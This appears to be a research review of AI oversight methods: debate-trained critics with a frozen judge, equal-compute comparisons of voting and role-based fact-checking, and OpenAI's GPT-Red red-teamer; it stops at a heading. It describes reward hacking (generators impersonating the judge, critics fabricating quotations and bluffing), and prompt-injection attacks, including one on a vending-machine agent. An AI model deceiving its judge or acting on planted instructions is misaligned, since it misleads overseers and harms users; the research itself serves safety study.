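A prompted critic relies on the skill it already has, while reinforcement learning rewards a critic for winning, which may make it better at finding errors or merely at fooling one particular judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success with trained debaters, on questions about texts that the judge couldn't read. Those debaters had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on mathematics problems.

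### A frozen judge as the source of reward

Kenton and colleagues started from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model judges the policy's answers and its verdicts serve as the reward. Developers can use RLAIF where no program can check the answer. Kenton and colleagues expect each generation of models to judge the training of the next, so they chose a judge weaker than the policy. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not update during training. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the validation problems (those held back from training). The policy began slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

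In the baseline, the policy acts only as a generator. It writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. In debate, the policy also acts as a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it before the judge decides. The judge never sees either role's private reasoning. It gives eight separate verdicts, and the generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour. If six of the eight favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets the other 0.25.

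Averaging eight verdicts reduces random noise in the reward but doesn't correct the judge's consistent mistakes. Less noise is useful because, according to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), an unreliable verifier can disproportionately harm what models learn through debate.

After training, a developer keeps only the generator's solutions. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say they mostly don't mind what the critic does, even if it lies, as long as the generator's solutions are correct and aligned.

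### Rising reward and falling accuracy

The researchers had the correct answers but withheld them from RLAIF and debate training, using them to measure accuracy and to train one comparison policy. They define reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct ones that it rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 correct solutions and 10 incorrect ones, the MCC is 0.52. If the policy then learns to be more persuasive and the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 25 incorrect ones, the average reward rises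 from 0.70 to 0.94, but the MCC falls to 0.29.

When the generator was trained without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. The generator learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments.

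One problem involved a boss who puts letters 1 to 9, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The generator assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, so it answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain. The judge accepted the solution, although much of the rest of it was imaginary approval, such as "Bob can't find flaws".

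The judge's written verdicts also shrank during training, from about 3,000 words to 500, and became more superficial. The judge never changed, so changes in the generator's writing must have caused the drop. In effect, the compute used to train the policy reduced the inference compute the judge used to check it.

Tricks that exploited the judge's weaknesses carried over easily to new problems. A policy trained on verified answers earned much higher reward on the training problems than on the validation problems, but the difference was small for a policy trained with a judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific.

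### A higher peak that lasted

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training instead of falling. These were the peak accuracies on the validation problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Verified answers raised the peak by 4.7 points over the judge alone, and debate raised it by 2.1, so debate recovered 45 per cent of the gap. This percentage is uncertain because the peak with verified answers comes from a single training run. If that run's true peak were 75.9 per cent, the bottom of its estimated range, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge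 that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

A developer would probably care more about what happens after the peak, because without correct answers to show when to stop, they would probably train the baseline past its high of 72.6 per cent. With debate, accuracy plateaus, and further training compute neither lowers nor raises it. The researchers don't know why the plateau is below the level reached with verified answers.

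Debate may not be the only cause of this stability. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. The debate policy had therefore been optimised less at any given step. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so there is no slower baseline for comparison. Slower training alone might delay the peak and the decline without raising the peak, so it could explain the long plateau more easily than the extra 2.1 points.

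Debate also used more compute because it needed a critique for every solution, a longer text for the judge to read and more training steps to reach the peak. No baseline received the same compute in another form, such as longer reasoning by the judge, so the experiment doesn't compare the methods at equal compute.

Other changes to the procedure didn't help. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, hacking began sooner than in the baseline. Making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered the peak and sped up the decline. In preliminary runs, debates that allowed draws or used a critic that didn't train alongside the generator did no better than the baseline. The result for the untrained critic fits poorly with the best-of-n experiments on untrained debaters, in which choosing stronger critiques made little difference. This may be because best-of-n can only pick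 from solutions the generator already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can find new ways around a fixed critic.

### Rebuttals for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words. The judge's MCC and the generator's accuracy held up best when the generator could rebut the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With a rebuttal, the generator's accuracy under the weakened judge was close to its accuracy under the normal judge with only a critique, so an extra turn from the stronger model made up for much of the inference compute taken away from the judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no benefit.

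Rebuttals also added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where the debaters were not trained. The judges that benefited from debate in those experiments usually checked the solution themselves, so they had less need of another turn than the weakened judge, which could hardly check solutions itself.

Training may also have given the rebuttals more false claims to correct. Against the weakened judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the generator had misread the problem, while Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree with a good solution. The two studies used different judges and different critics, so it is unclear which difference matters more. In its rebuttals, the generator learned to use capital letters and to accuse the critic, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read the rebuttals.

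### The limit on the critic's words

All of these gains depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour longer text. The critic also had the advantage of going second, as Kenton and colleagues explain in their post. It could tailor its critique to the generator's solution, while the generator had to write a solution that would hold up against any critique.

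Penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit prevented the collapse. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and training curves and peak accuracy were similar under all three. It applied only to the text the judge read, and the critic's private reasoning had no length limit. More inference compute could therefore still improve the critique, but the critic couldn't use it to overwhelm the judge with long critiques.

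A short critique can be enough for a judge to reject a wrong solution. In one debate, the generator had to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. It treated three ratios of those numbers as the roots of a cubic equation and used a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for all three roots to be real. Its answer was about 15.86, just below the true minimum of about 15.97. Under a 100-word limit, the critic pointed out that the equation has only one real root at the generator's supposed minimum, and the judge ruled against the solution.

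But a word limit also excludes some legitimate criticism. In the circuit protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, the critic only has to name one faulty gate, so a short critique is enough. Solutions written in ordinary prose skip steps, and explaining why a skipped step fails can take more than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but don't measure how many errors went unexplained.

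The researchers found that a critic can learn more than it conveys to the judge. In a separate experiment, they trained the critic with the correct answers while keeping the generator fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either problem would limit what a developer could gain by putting more compute into the critic alone.

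Instructions in the prompt had a much less lasting effect than the word limit. One prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, critics with either prompt rarely conceded and often quibbled over the wording of the problem. Similarly, when a prompt told the generator to give convincing wrong answers, accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak. The word limit lasted because exceeding it reduced the critic's reward, and other rules probably have to be enforced through the reward to survive long training.

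Human judges might need similar protection, but the evidence is weaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people judged debates about detective stories in which one side sometimes used one of four manipulative styles. Together, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Longer arguments had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but no style alone had a statistically significant effect. The longer arguments also included an extra reason, so length was not the only change.

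### A critic that did exploit the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and reported both higher accuracy and a critic that learned to exploit the judge. Their debaters came from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and worked on competition mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the weaker judge. Debate raised accuracy more than the judge alone did, but less than verified answers did. They report results from only one random seed.

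Meanwhile, their judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. In the version that gave the critic two turns, it first said that the solution looked right, then attacked it in its closing statement, when the generator could no longer reply.

Accuracy could rise even as the judge got worse because rejecting correct solutions does less damage than accepting wrong ones. The kind of reinforcement learning that Wells and colleagues used compares solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts correct solutions 30 per cent of the time and wrong ones 10 per cent, most solutions are rejected, but correct ones still receive more reward than the average, so training still favours them. In DeepMind's baseline, the generator could receive more reward for being persuasive than for being correct, so training favoured persuasion.

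Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the difficulty of the task. They say the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, which left little to learn, so Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the policy's parameters.

Task difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic came to dominate on the harder problems and with the more capable models when it had no word limit. Wells and colleagues' 768-token cap also applied to the visible critiques, but it allows more than 500 words, over three times DeepMind's highest limit. The difference in critique length therefore fits both studies' results better than task difficulty does.

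The judge's strength also seems to matter. When Wells and colleagues used the Qwen model itself as the judge, the critic's exploitation grew more slowly and remained less severe. DeepMind's weakened judge accepted the critic's bluffs despite the word limit. A direct test of the limit's effect would repeat Wells and colleagues' experiment with a 100-word limit and no other changes.

### Sizes and budgets that remain untested

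DeepMind trained one size of policy against one judge, which it also tested in a weakened form, so its results can't show whether debate's advantage grows or shrinks with scale. In their post, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. If so, a larger judge would only delay the decline. The policy hacked the weakened judge faster, which fits this hypothesis, but two strengths of judge are too few to show how long a given increase in size would delay the decline.

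In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to play prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to stop a debater from hiding a flaw in an argument too complex to search. A more capable model supplied the verdicts that the estimator learned to match. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative exchanges instead of moving towards truthful arguments. Guan and Hou argue that ordinary training doesn't reliably find the behaviour that the theory rewards, and that small scale isn't the only reason. But they trained only one size of model, and even before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so larger models might behave differently.

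To find out whether more compute improves debate in reinforcement learning, researchers would have to train policies of several sizes against judges of several sizes, with several amounts of compute, and give the baseline the same extra compute that debate uses for critiques. They would also need to record whether the word limit still works at each size. Kenton and colleagues see the human role as designing the rules of debate, auditing the results and revising the protocol. If every new policy needs a different limit, people will have to repeat that work no matter how much compute they have.

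## A larger model, repeated votes or assigned roles at equal cost

In DeepMind's debate experiment, no baseline received the compute that debate used for critiques. Comparing methods at equal compute takes far fewer resources when the models need no further training, and several teams have run such comparisons since 2025. In many of these tests, models answer questions instead of judging another model's work, but an overseer faces the same choice between using compute for a larger model, more attempts by the same model, or a procedure with several roles.

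### Why the baseline needs the same budget

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, a Qwen model was right 25.6 per cent of the time in a single attempt, using about 200 tokens, and 58.8 per cent of the time when copies of it debated, using about 18,200. When the model corrected its answers without any exchange between copies, it was right 61.0 per cent of the time, using about 5,400 tokens. The 33-point gain of debate over a single attempt therefore can't be attributed to the exchange between copies, because self-correction did at least as well with less than a third of the tokens.

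### Three ways to check 300 claims

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared a larger model, repeated votes and assigned roles on one fact-checking task. It used 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. The reference verdict was "supported" for 105 claims, "refuted" for 105, "not enough information" for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45. For each claim, every method read the same passages, usually eight, a mix of notes on that claim and notes on other claims. No method could search for more, so the study tested how well each one read and judged the evidence, not how well it found evidence.

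A single judge reads the packet and returns one of the four verdicts. The vote asks the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and takes the majority verdict. The third method, which Pavlíček and colleagues call a Tribunal, divides the work:

1. An advocate and a challenger separately propose findings for or against the claim, each with quotations from the packet.
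2. A program discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor reads the remaining quotations and decides whether they show the claim to be true, false or neither. It can't see who proposed a finding or which side the finding was meant to support.
4. The program admits a finding if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and the finding passes some further rules. It then derives the verdict from the admitted findings.

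A verdict reached this way is called a certificate. If the program accepts no findings, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues also combined the methods, using the certificate when there was one and the single judge's verdict otherwise.

The main models were two versions of Qwen 3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters (9B and 27B). "Decided" in the table means any verdict except "not enough information".

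| Method | Correct, of 300 | Decided | Decided verdicts that were correct | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 | 46 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 | 123 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 | 192 |
| 9B judge corrected by 9B Tribunal | 195 | – | – | about 21,000 | 157 |
| 9B Tribunal alone | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 | 111 |
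| 27B Tribunal alone | 156 | 153 | 79% | 16,709 | 299 |

With four other assignments of models to roles, the Tribunal alone got between 153 and 164 claims right.

The compute for a token grows roughly with the number of parameters. By that measure, the 27B judge used 2.8 times as much compute as the 9B judge, the vote used 5 times as much, and the corrected judge used 5.6 times as much. The larger judge added the least compute of the three upgrades, but it made the results worse by 10.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 4.7 to 15.3).

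The vote improved on the single 9B judge by 3.3 points (0.3 to 6.7), and the Tribunal's corrections improved on it by 3.0 (0 to 6.0). Both gains are small for a test in which the correctness of 8 per cent of claims changed between the single judge and the vote. The gap between the vote and the corrected judge was one claim, and the interval is consistent with an advantage of three or four points for either. Assigning roles thus helped about as much as repetition at about the same cost, although a certificate also records quotations that a person can inspect.

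### How often each method decides

The 27B judge lost mainly because it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B judge. One claim named two men who had received eight-month prison sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B judge answered "supported", which matched the reference verdict, and the 27B judge answered "not enough information".

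The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger model followed it more literally. Pavlíček and colleagues developed that prompt with the 9B model and didn't try one suited to the 27B model. They also turned off reasoning in every model. Either choice could have hurt the larger model's performance as a judge.

The ranking also depends on the penalty for a wrong verdict. The 9B judge made 153 correct decisions and 50 wrong ones, and the 27B judge made 118 and 28. Suppose a correct decision earns one point, "not enough information" earns nothing and a wrong decision loses w points. The 27B judge beats the 9B judge once w exceeds about 1.6, and beats the vote once w exceeds about 2.1. A developer who worries more about false verdicts than missing ones might reasonably pick the 27B judge, even though it came ten points behind.

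Abstention alone also explains the Tribunal's poor result. The 9B Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, and the 9B judge was right on 63 of them. A verdict of "conflicting evidence" requires the auditor to accept findings on both sides, which happened in only 2 of the study's 958 certificates. The Tribunal could therefore almost never classify the 45 conflicting claims correctly.

Some abstentions came from hand-written rules in the program. One claim put tourism at 24 per cent of Kenya's GDP, while three passages gave 10, 10.9 and 8.2 per cent. The 9B and 27B judges both refuted it, but the Tribunal abstained under all six assignments of models. In the 27B hearing, both proposers and the auditor agreed that the claim was false, but the program rejected the finding because one rule requires a claim to state the period of any numerical comparison. Rules like this blocked between 6 and 15 per cent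 of proposed findings. A better model can't overrule them, and they are the kind of structure that Sutton warns about.

The larger model's caution helped when Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant notes and left only passages about other claims. The 9B judge still gave verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. The 9B Tribunal gave verdicts on 38, or 25 with a 27B auditor. In one case, the Tribunal refuted the claim that a year of veganism saves 365 animals based on a passage about a prank website called React 365. The program had confirmed that the quotation was genuine, but it could not check whether the passage was about the same subject as the claim.

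### The auditor's influence

Pavlíček and colleagues found that between 77 and 81 per cent of certificates were correct in all six assignments of models to roles, although they had expected a larger auditor to make certificates more reliable. The figure was 79 per cent with 9B proposers and a 27B auditor, and 81 per cent with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor.

The auditor's model affected which claims the Tribunal got right. Swapping the 9B and 27B auditors changed the correctness of 19 to 20 per cent of claims, while swapping the proposers changed 8 to 10 per cent, about as much as reordering the passages and voting. When both auditors received findings from the same 9B proposers, the 9B auditor accepted 106 supporting findings and the 27B auditor accepted 68. The Tribunal therefore behaved much like another judge that reads one quotation at a time, and it was as likely to leave a claim undecided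 as the model in the auditor's role. Pavlíček and colleagues hadn't predicted this pattern, so it needs a separate test.

Certificates improved every judge they corrected by 3 to 10 points, but each role assignment also overturned six to eight correct verdicts. The 27B judge gained the most, reaching 186 correct verdicts when 27B proposers worked with a 9B auditor. The 9B judge alone reaches the same number in 46 seconds.

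### Errors that models share

A checker adds little if it fails on the same claims as the judge. Pavlíček and colleagues measured this with

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of claims on which two methods are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share their accuracies would produce if their errors were independent. Two judges that are each right 80 per cent of the time would coincide on 68 per cent of claims by chance. If they coincide on 84 per cent, κ is 0.5.

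Using models from different developers, a common way to seek independent errors, didn't work here. The 27B Qwen judge and a 31B Gemma judge had a κ of 0.78 and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. The two sizes of Qwen had a κ of only 0.52. The Tribunal's certificates were no more independent of the 27B judge with a Gemma auditor than with a Qwen one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are individually accurate. Panels of more accurate judges may therefore perform worse than the judges' individual accuracy suggests.

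Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for n judges whose errors have equal pairwise correlation ρ, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the same figure. Its value approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would amount to fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families counted as about 2.2 independent votes.

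*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 models beat its best member on only one of three datasets. On one dataset, all 32 disagreed with the human verdict on the same 38 items. Some of those items may simply be hard, so the overlap doesn't prove that the models share a bias.

### Debate against voting

Tests in which models debate without a separate judge mostly agree with the Tribunal result. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open models on mathematics and general knowledge. Average accuracy was 80.4 per cent for one answer, 84.4 for three copies of a model debating over three rounds and 84.8 for a vote over nine independent answers. Both debate and the vote generated nine answers, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens because the debaters reread each other's work. Teams of different models also scored about one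 percentage point lower when they debated than when they voted.

A comparison can be unfair to the structured method even when budgets are equal. In Ferreira and colleagues' original runs, debate trailed a closely matched vote by 1.8 points. Some transcripts had exceeded the software's length limit, so models returned empty answers. Fixing this problem removed the deficit.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers an explanation for why debate adds so little. In its model, each debater has a degree of belief in each possible answer and counts its peers' answers as further evidence. For example, on a question with two possible answers, each debater might start with six counts for the right answer and four for the wrong one. Five answers drawn from such debaters contain, on average, three right and two wrong. Adding these brings the totals to nine and six, so belief in the right answer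 is still 60 per cent. A majority vote over five independent answers would be right 68 per cent of the time.

The calculation assumes that debaters count answers without weighing the reasons behind them. Real debaters do somewhat better. Ferreira and colleagues found that 7.6 per cent of debaters' answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0 per cent from right to wrong, but voting still did at least as well on the same budget. Debate has beaten voting in some studies. *MADIAVE* (2025) had GPT-4o infer unstated attributes of products, and with ten calls each, debate scored 87.9 per cent and voting 86.7 per cent.

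*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one continuous attempt with five multi-agent designs, with reasoning tokens capped, on questions that required models to combine several facts. The single attempt was best or statistically tied with the best except at the smallest budget, where models hardly reasoned. Tran and Kiela argue that messages between agents are derived from the original context, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. They assume that the model uses its whole context well. When they replaced 70 per cent of the context with random tokens, a chain of agents did better than the single attempt. The chain did not overtake the single attempt when they added irrelevant sentences, which fits the finding that the Tribunal did not beat the vote on packets that contained irrelevant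 passages.

### When a larger model wins

The result for model size conflicts more sharply with earlier work. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 models on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. One call to the 70B model answered 64.3 per cent correctly. Every arrangement of the 8B model, including votes and debates, stayed below 53 per cent, even when it used more compute than the 70B call.

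Differences between the tasks could explain both results. Llama had to answer from what it had learned in training, and repeated calls can't supply a fact that the 8B model never learned. The fact-checking packets supplied the evidence, so the 9B judge mainly had to read it. Llama also had to choose an answer, whereas the fact-checking judges could return "not enough information", and the larger judge lost its points by doing so. The Llama models also differed more in size, almost ninefold compared with less than threefold for the fact-checking judges. Testing both pairs of models on the same claims, while varying whether they receive evidence and whether they may abstain, would show which difference matters.

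The same reasoning explains a disagreement about which role benefits most from a larger model. Wunderlich and colleagues' best method was mixture-of-agents, in which several proposers write answers, read one another's and improve on them before an aggregator writes the final one. With 70B proposers, using an 8B aggregator cut accuracy only from 71.4 to 69.6 per cent. With 8B proposers, accuracy was only 52.9 per cent even with a 70B aggregator. Those proposers had to produce the answer, while the Tribunal's proposers only had to point to passages that the auditor could already read. A larger model probably helps most in the role that does the hardest part of the task.

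It is less clear whether structure gains on repetition as budgets grow. In Wunderlich and colleagues' tests, with the 70B model and about 20 times the compute of a single call, voting reached 68.7 per cent, debate 70.0 and mixture-of-agents 71.4. Voting had levelled off at about ten answers, while mixture-of-agents was still improving. In Tran and Kiela's tests, debate trailed the single attempt by 3.0 points at a budget of 1,000 reasoning tokens and by 0.6 at 10,000. Both trends favour structure at larger budgets, but each of Wunderlich and colleagues' scores is uncertain by about 3 points, and Tran and Kiela's models often used far fewer tokens than the larger budgets allowed. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the vote and the Tribunal at only one budget each and found a near-tie, so either method could come out ahead with more compute.

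## GPT-Red: an automated red-teamer trained with production-scale compute

Red-teamers look for inputs that make a model give bad answers, whereas reward models and debate judges assess answers a model has already given. For years, developers relied mainly on people for red-teaming. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to automate this work. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models, and the researchers call it the largest documented safety training run.

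### Red-teaming by hand

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers to try to get harmful responses from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The workers made 38,961 attempts, but about 50 of them accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the total. Some kept reusing the same template because their pay depended on the number of conversations. Nobody tried to get harmful code from the models, although their training data included some code. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that manual red-teaming is expensive, and possibly slow, at scale.

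They also reported that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types of model showed no trend. However, this trend appeared only in scores from the preference model that had supplied the reward during training. The attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any type. Reviewers and the original attackers also didn't agree well on what counted as a success, reaching 0.32 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. An automated red-teamer therefore needs a clear definition of success as well as a large compute budget.

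### How the attacker and defenders train each other

GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input to make it act against the wishes of its developer or user. These can be direct, in a chat message, or indirect, in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a file. GPT-Red also attempts jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with requests it has learned to refuse.

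OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders improve by competing. Each round works as follows:

1. The training system picks a task and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could insert text and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to delete a directory.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
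4. Automatic checks give the attacker no reward if the attack breaks the rules.
5. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack now in its input.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal within the rules, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender's reward must also depend on completing its tasks, because a defender that refused every task would resist every attack. Wallace and colleagues studied the training process in a smaller self-play run. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another.

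Wallace and colleagues say they scaled the inference compute an attacker uses on each attack, the variety of environments it trains in, and the training compute. They ran controlled experiments on parts of this setup, which help separate the effect of compute from the effect of design.

### Separate attempts and successive revisions

In the cleanest of these experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared two ways for an attacker to use inference compute. It can make many independent attempts, or it can see how the defender responded to one attempt before writing the next. The attacker had no red-teaming training, and on each task it had to make the defender break a developer's instruction. An attack counted as successful if at least one attempt worked.

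More queries to the defender raised the success rate of both methods, revising and making independent attempts. Revising did better at the same number of queries, and its lead was largest when the number of queries was high. In the invented example at the start of this report, the designed method instead lost its lead as compute grew.

Even with the same number of queries, an attacker that revises its attempts probably uses more compute than one that makes independent attempts, because it must reread its earlier attempts and the defender's responses. But its advantage probably comes mainly from the new information in each response, which independent attempts don't use. In the fact-checking and debate experiments, by contrast, the extra roles mostly reworked evidence that a single judge already had.

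Training then made the attacker better at using the same tool. GPT-Red was trained from GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 without that training is a good baseline. With the same number of queries, GPT-Red succeeded more often, and it also tended to make more queries. In another test, both models attacked a coding agent to extract data in ten scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios for the same number of tokens, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. This comparison holds inference compute equal but leaves out the compute used to train GPT-Red.

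### Frozen attackers, trained attackers and several defenders

A red-teamer is most useful to a developer if its attacks make the next model more robust. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three attackers: a frozen model instructed to attack, the same kind of model that could also query the defender, and an attacker trained alongside the defender. The defender that faced the trained attacker improved fastest and finished the most robust when tested on direct injections held out from training.

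However, training the attacker took extra compute. A fair comparison would give the frozen attacker the same amount for a longer search, but Wallace and colleagues don't report one. Their results therefore don't separate the effect of training from the effect of the extra compute.

There is some evidence that training against a changing defender helps in itself. Later versions of the self-play attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker kept its ability to beat old opponents as it adapted to new ones. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker and left the defender unchanged, the attacker became good at beating that defender but did worse against others, and was more likely to settle on a few kinds of attack. They give no figures for this comparison.

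In preliminary runs, self-play against a single defender often had the same problem, with the attacker settling on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths led it to target each one's particular weakness. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each one against the other eight. Many attacks worked only on some of the defenders, so the attacker had adapted to its opponents instead of finding one attack that beat them all.

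Red-teamers trained by reinforcement learning often repeat themselves. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on defending agents against prompt injection, recent methods counter this by encouraging attacks that differ in surface wording. A varied group of defenders may be a better remedy, since an attacker can reword the same idea endlessly without exposing a new weakness. The improvement in variety seems to come from using such a group, but Wallace and colleagues report no comparison of one defender with several at the same compute, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

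### One large run and no scaling curve

GPT-Red is unusual for how much compute went into training it, but the experiments provide the least evidence about the effect of that compute. Wallace and colleagues say only that the total was roughly similar to the compute used for reinforcement learning on recent GPT-5 models. Their graphs show attackers and defenders improving during a run, but don't compare finished red-teamers trained with different amounts of compute. There is no fitted scaling law, so nobody can calculate how much better a red-teamer trained with ten times the compute would be.

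OpenAI trained a series of earlier red-teamers over about six months, each with more compute than the last. Comparing them isn't enough to show how compute affects performance, because the models that OpenAI could start from and attack also changed during those months. To isolate the effect of compute, OpenAI would have to train several red-teamers from the same starting model, in the same environments and against the same defenders, and stop them at different compute budgets.

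Wallace and colleagues don't test the variety of environments separately either. They conclude that robustness improves when attacker search, self-play compute and environments grow together, which is a fair description of what they did. But they show the separate effect of only attacker search, with the other factors held fixed.

### Comparison with human attackers

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, states that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of test scenarios, while people found one in 13 per cent. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios came from a public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). OpenAI recreated the competition's environments internally and had its models write new attacks for them.

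GPT-5.5, which had no red-teaming training, roughly matched the human attackers when it had to write an attack without testing it. Its success rate rose considerably when it could query the target, and GPT-Red's was higher still. So general capability was enough to reach the human level in this test, and GPT-Red's large lead over the humans came from querying and specialised training.

The comparison doesn't control for cost. According to Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes, and about 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded. OpenAI doesn't say how much it spent on training GPT-Red or running its attacks. Training is a one-off expense that OpenAI can spread over many later tests, so GPT-Red could cost far more than a competition in total and still be cheaper per attack.

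People had also done part of the work in advance by giving each scenario an agent, a goal and a place to insert the attack. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, had to think of harms to look for. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they write that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't cover.

However, GPT-Red can work outside its training scenarios. OpenAI gave it a description of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, along with a simulation to practice on. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its assigned goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

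### How robust GPT-5.6 became

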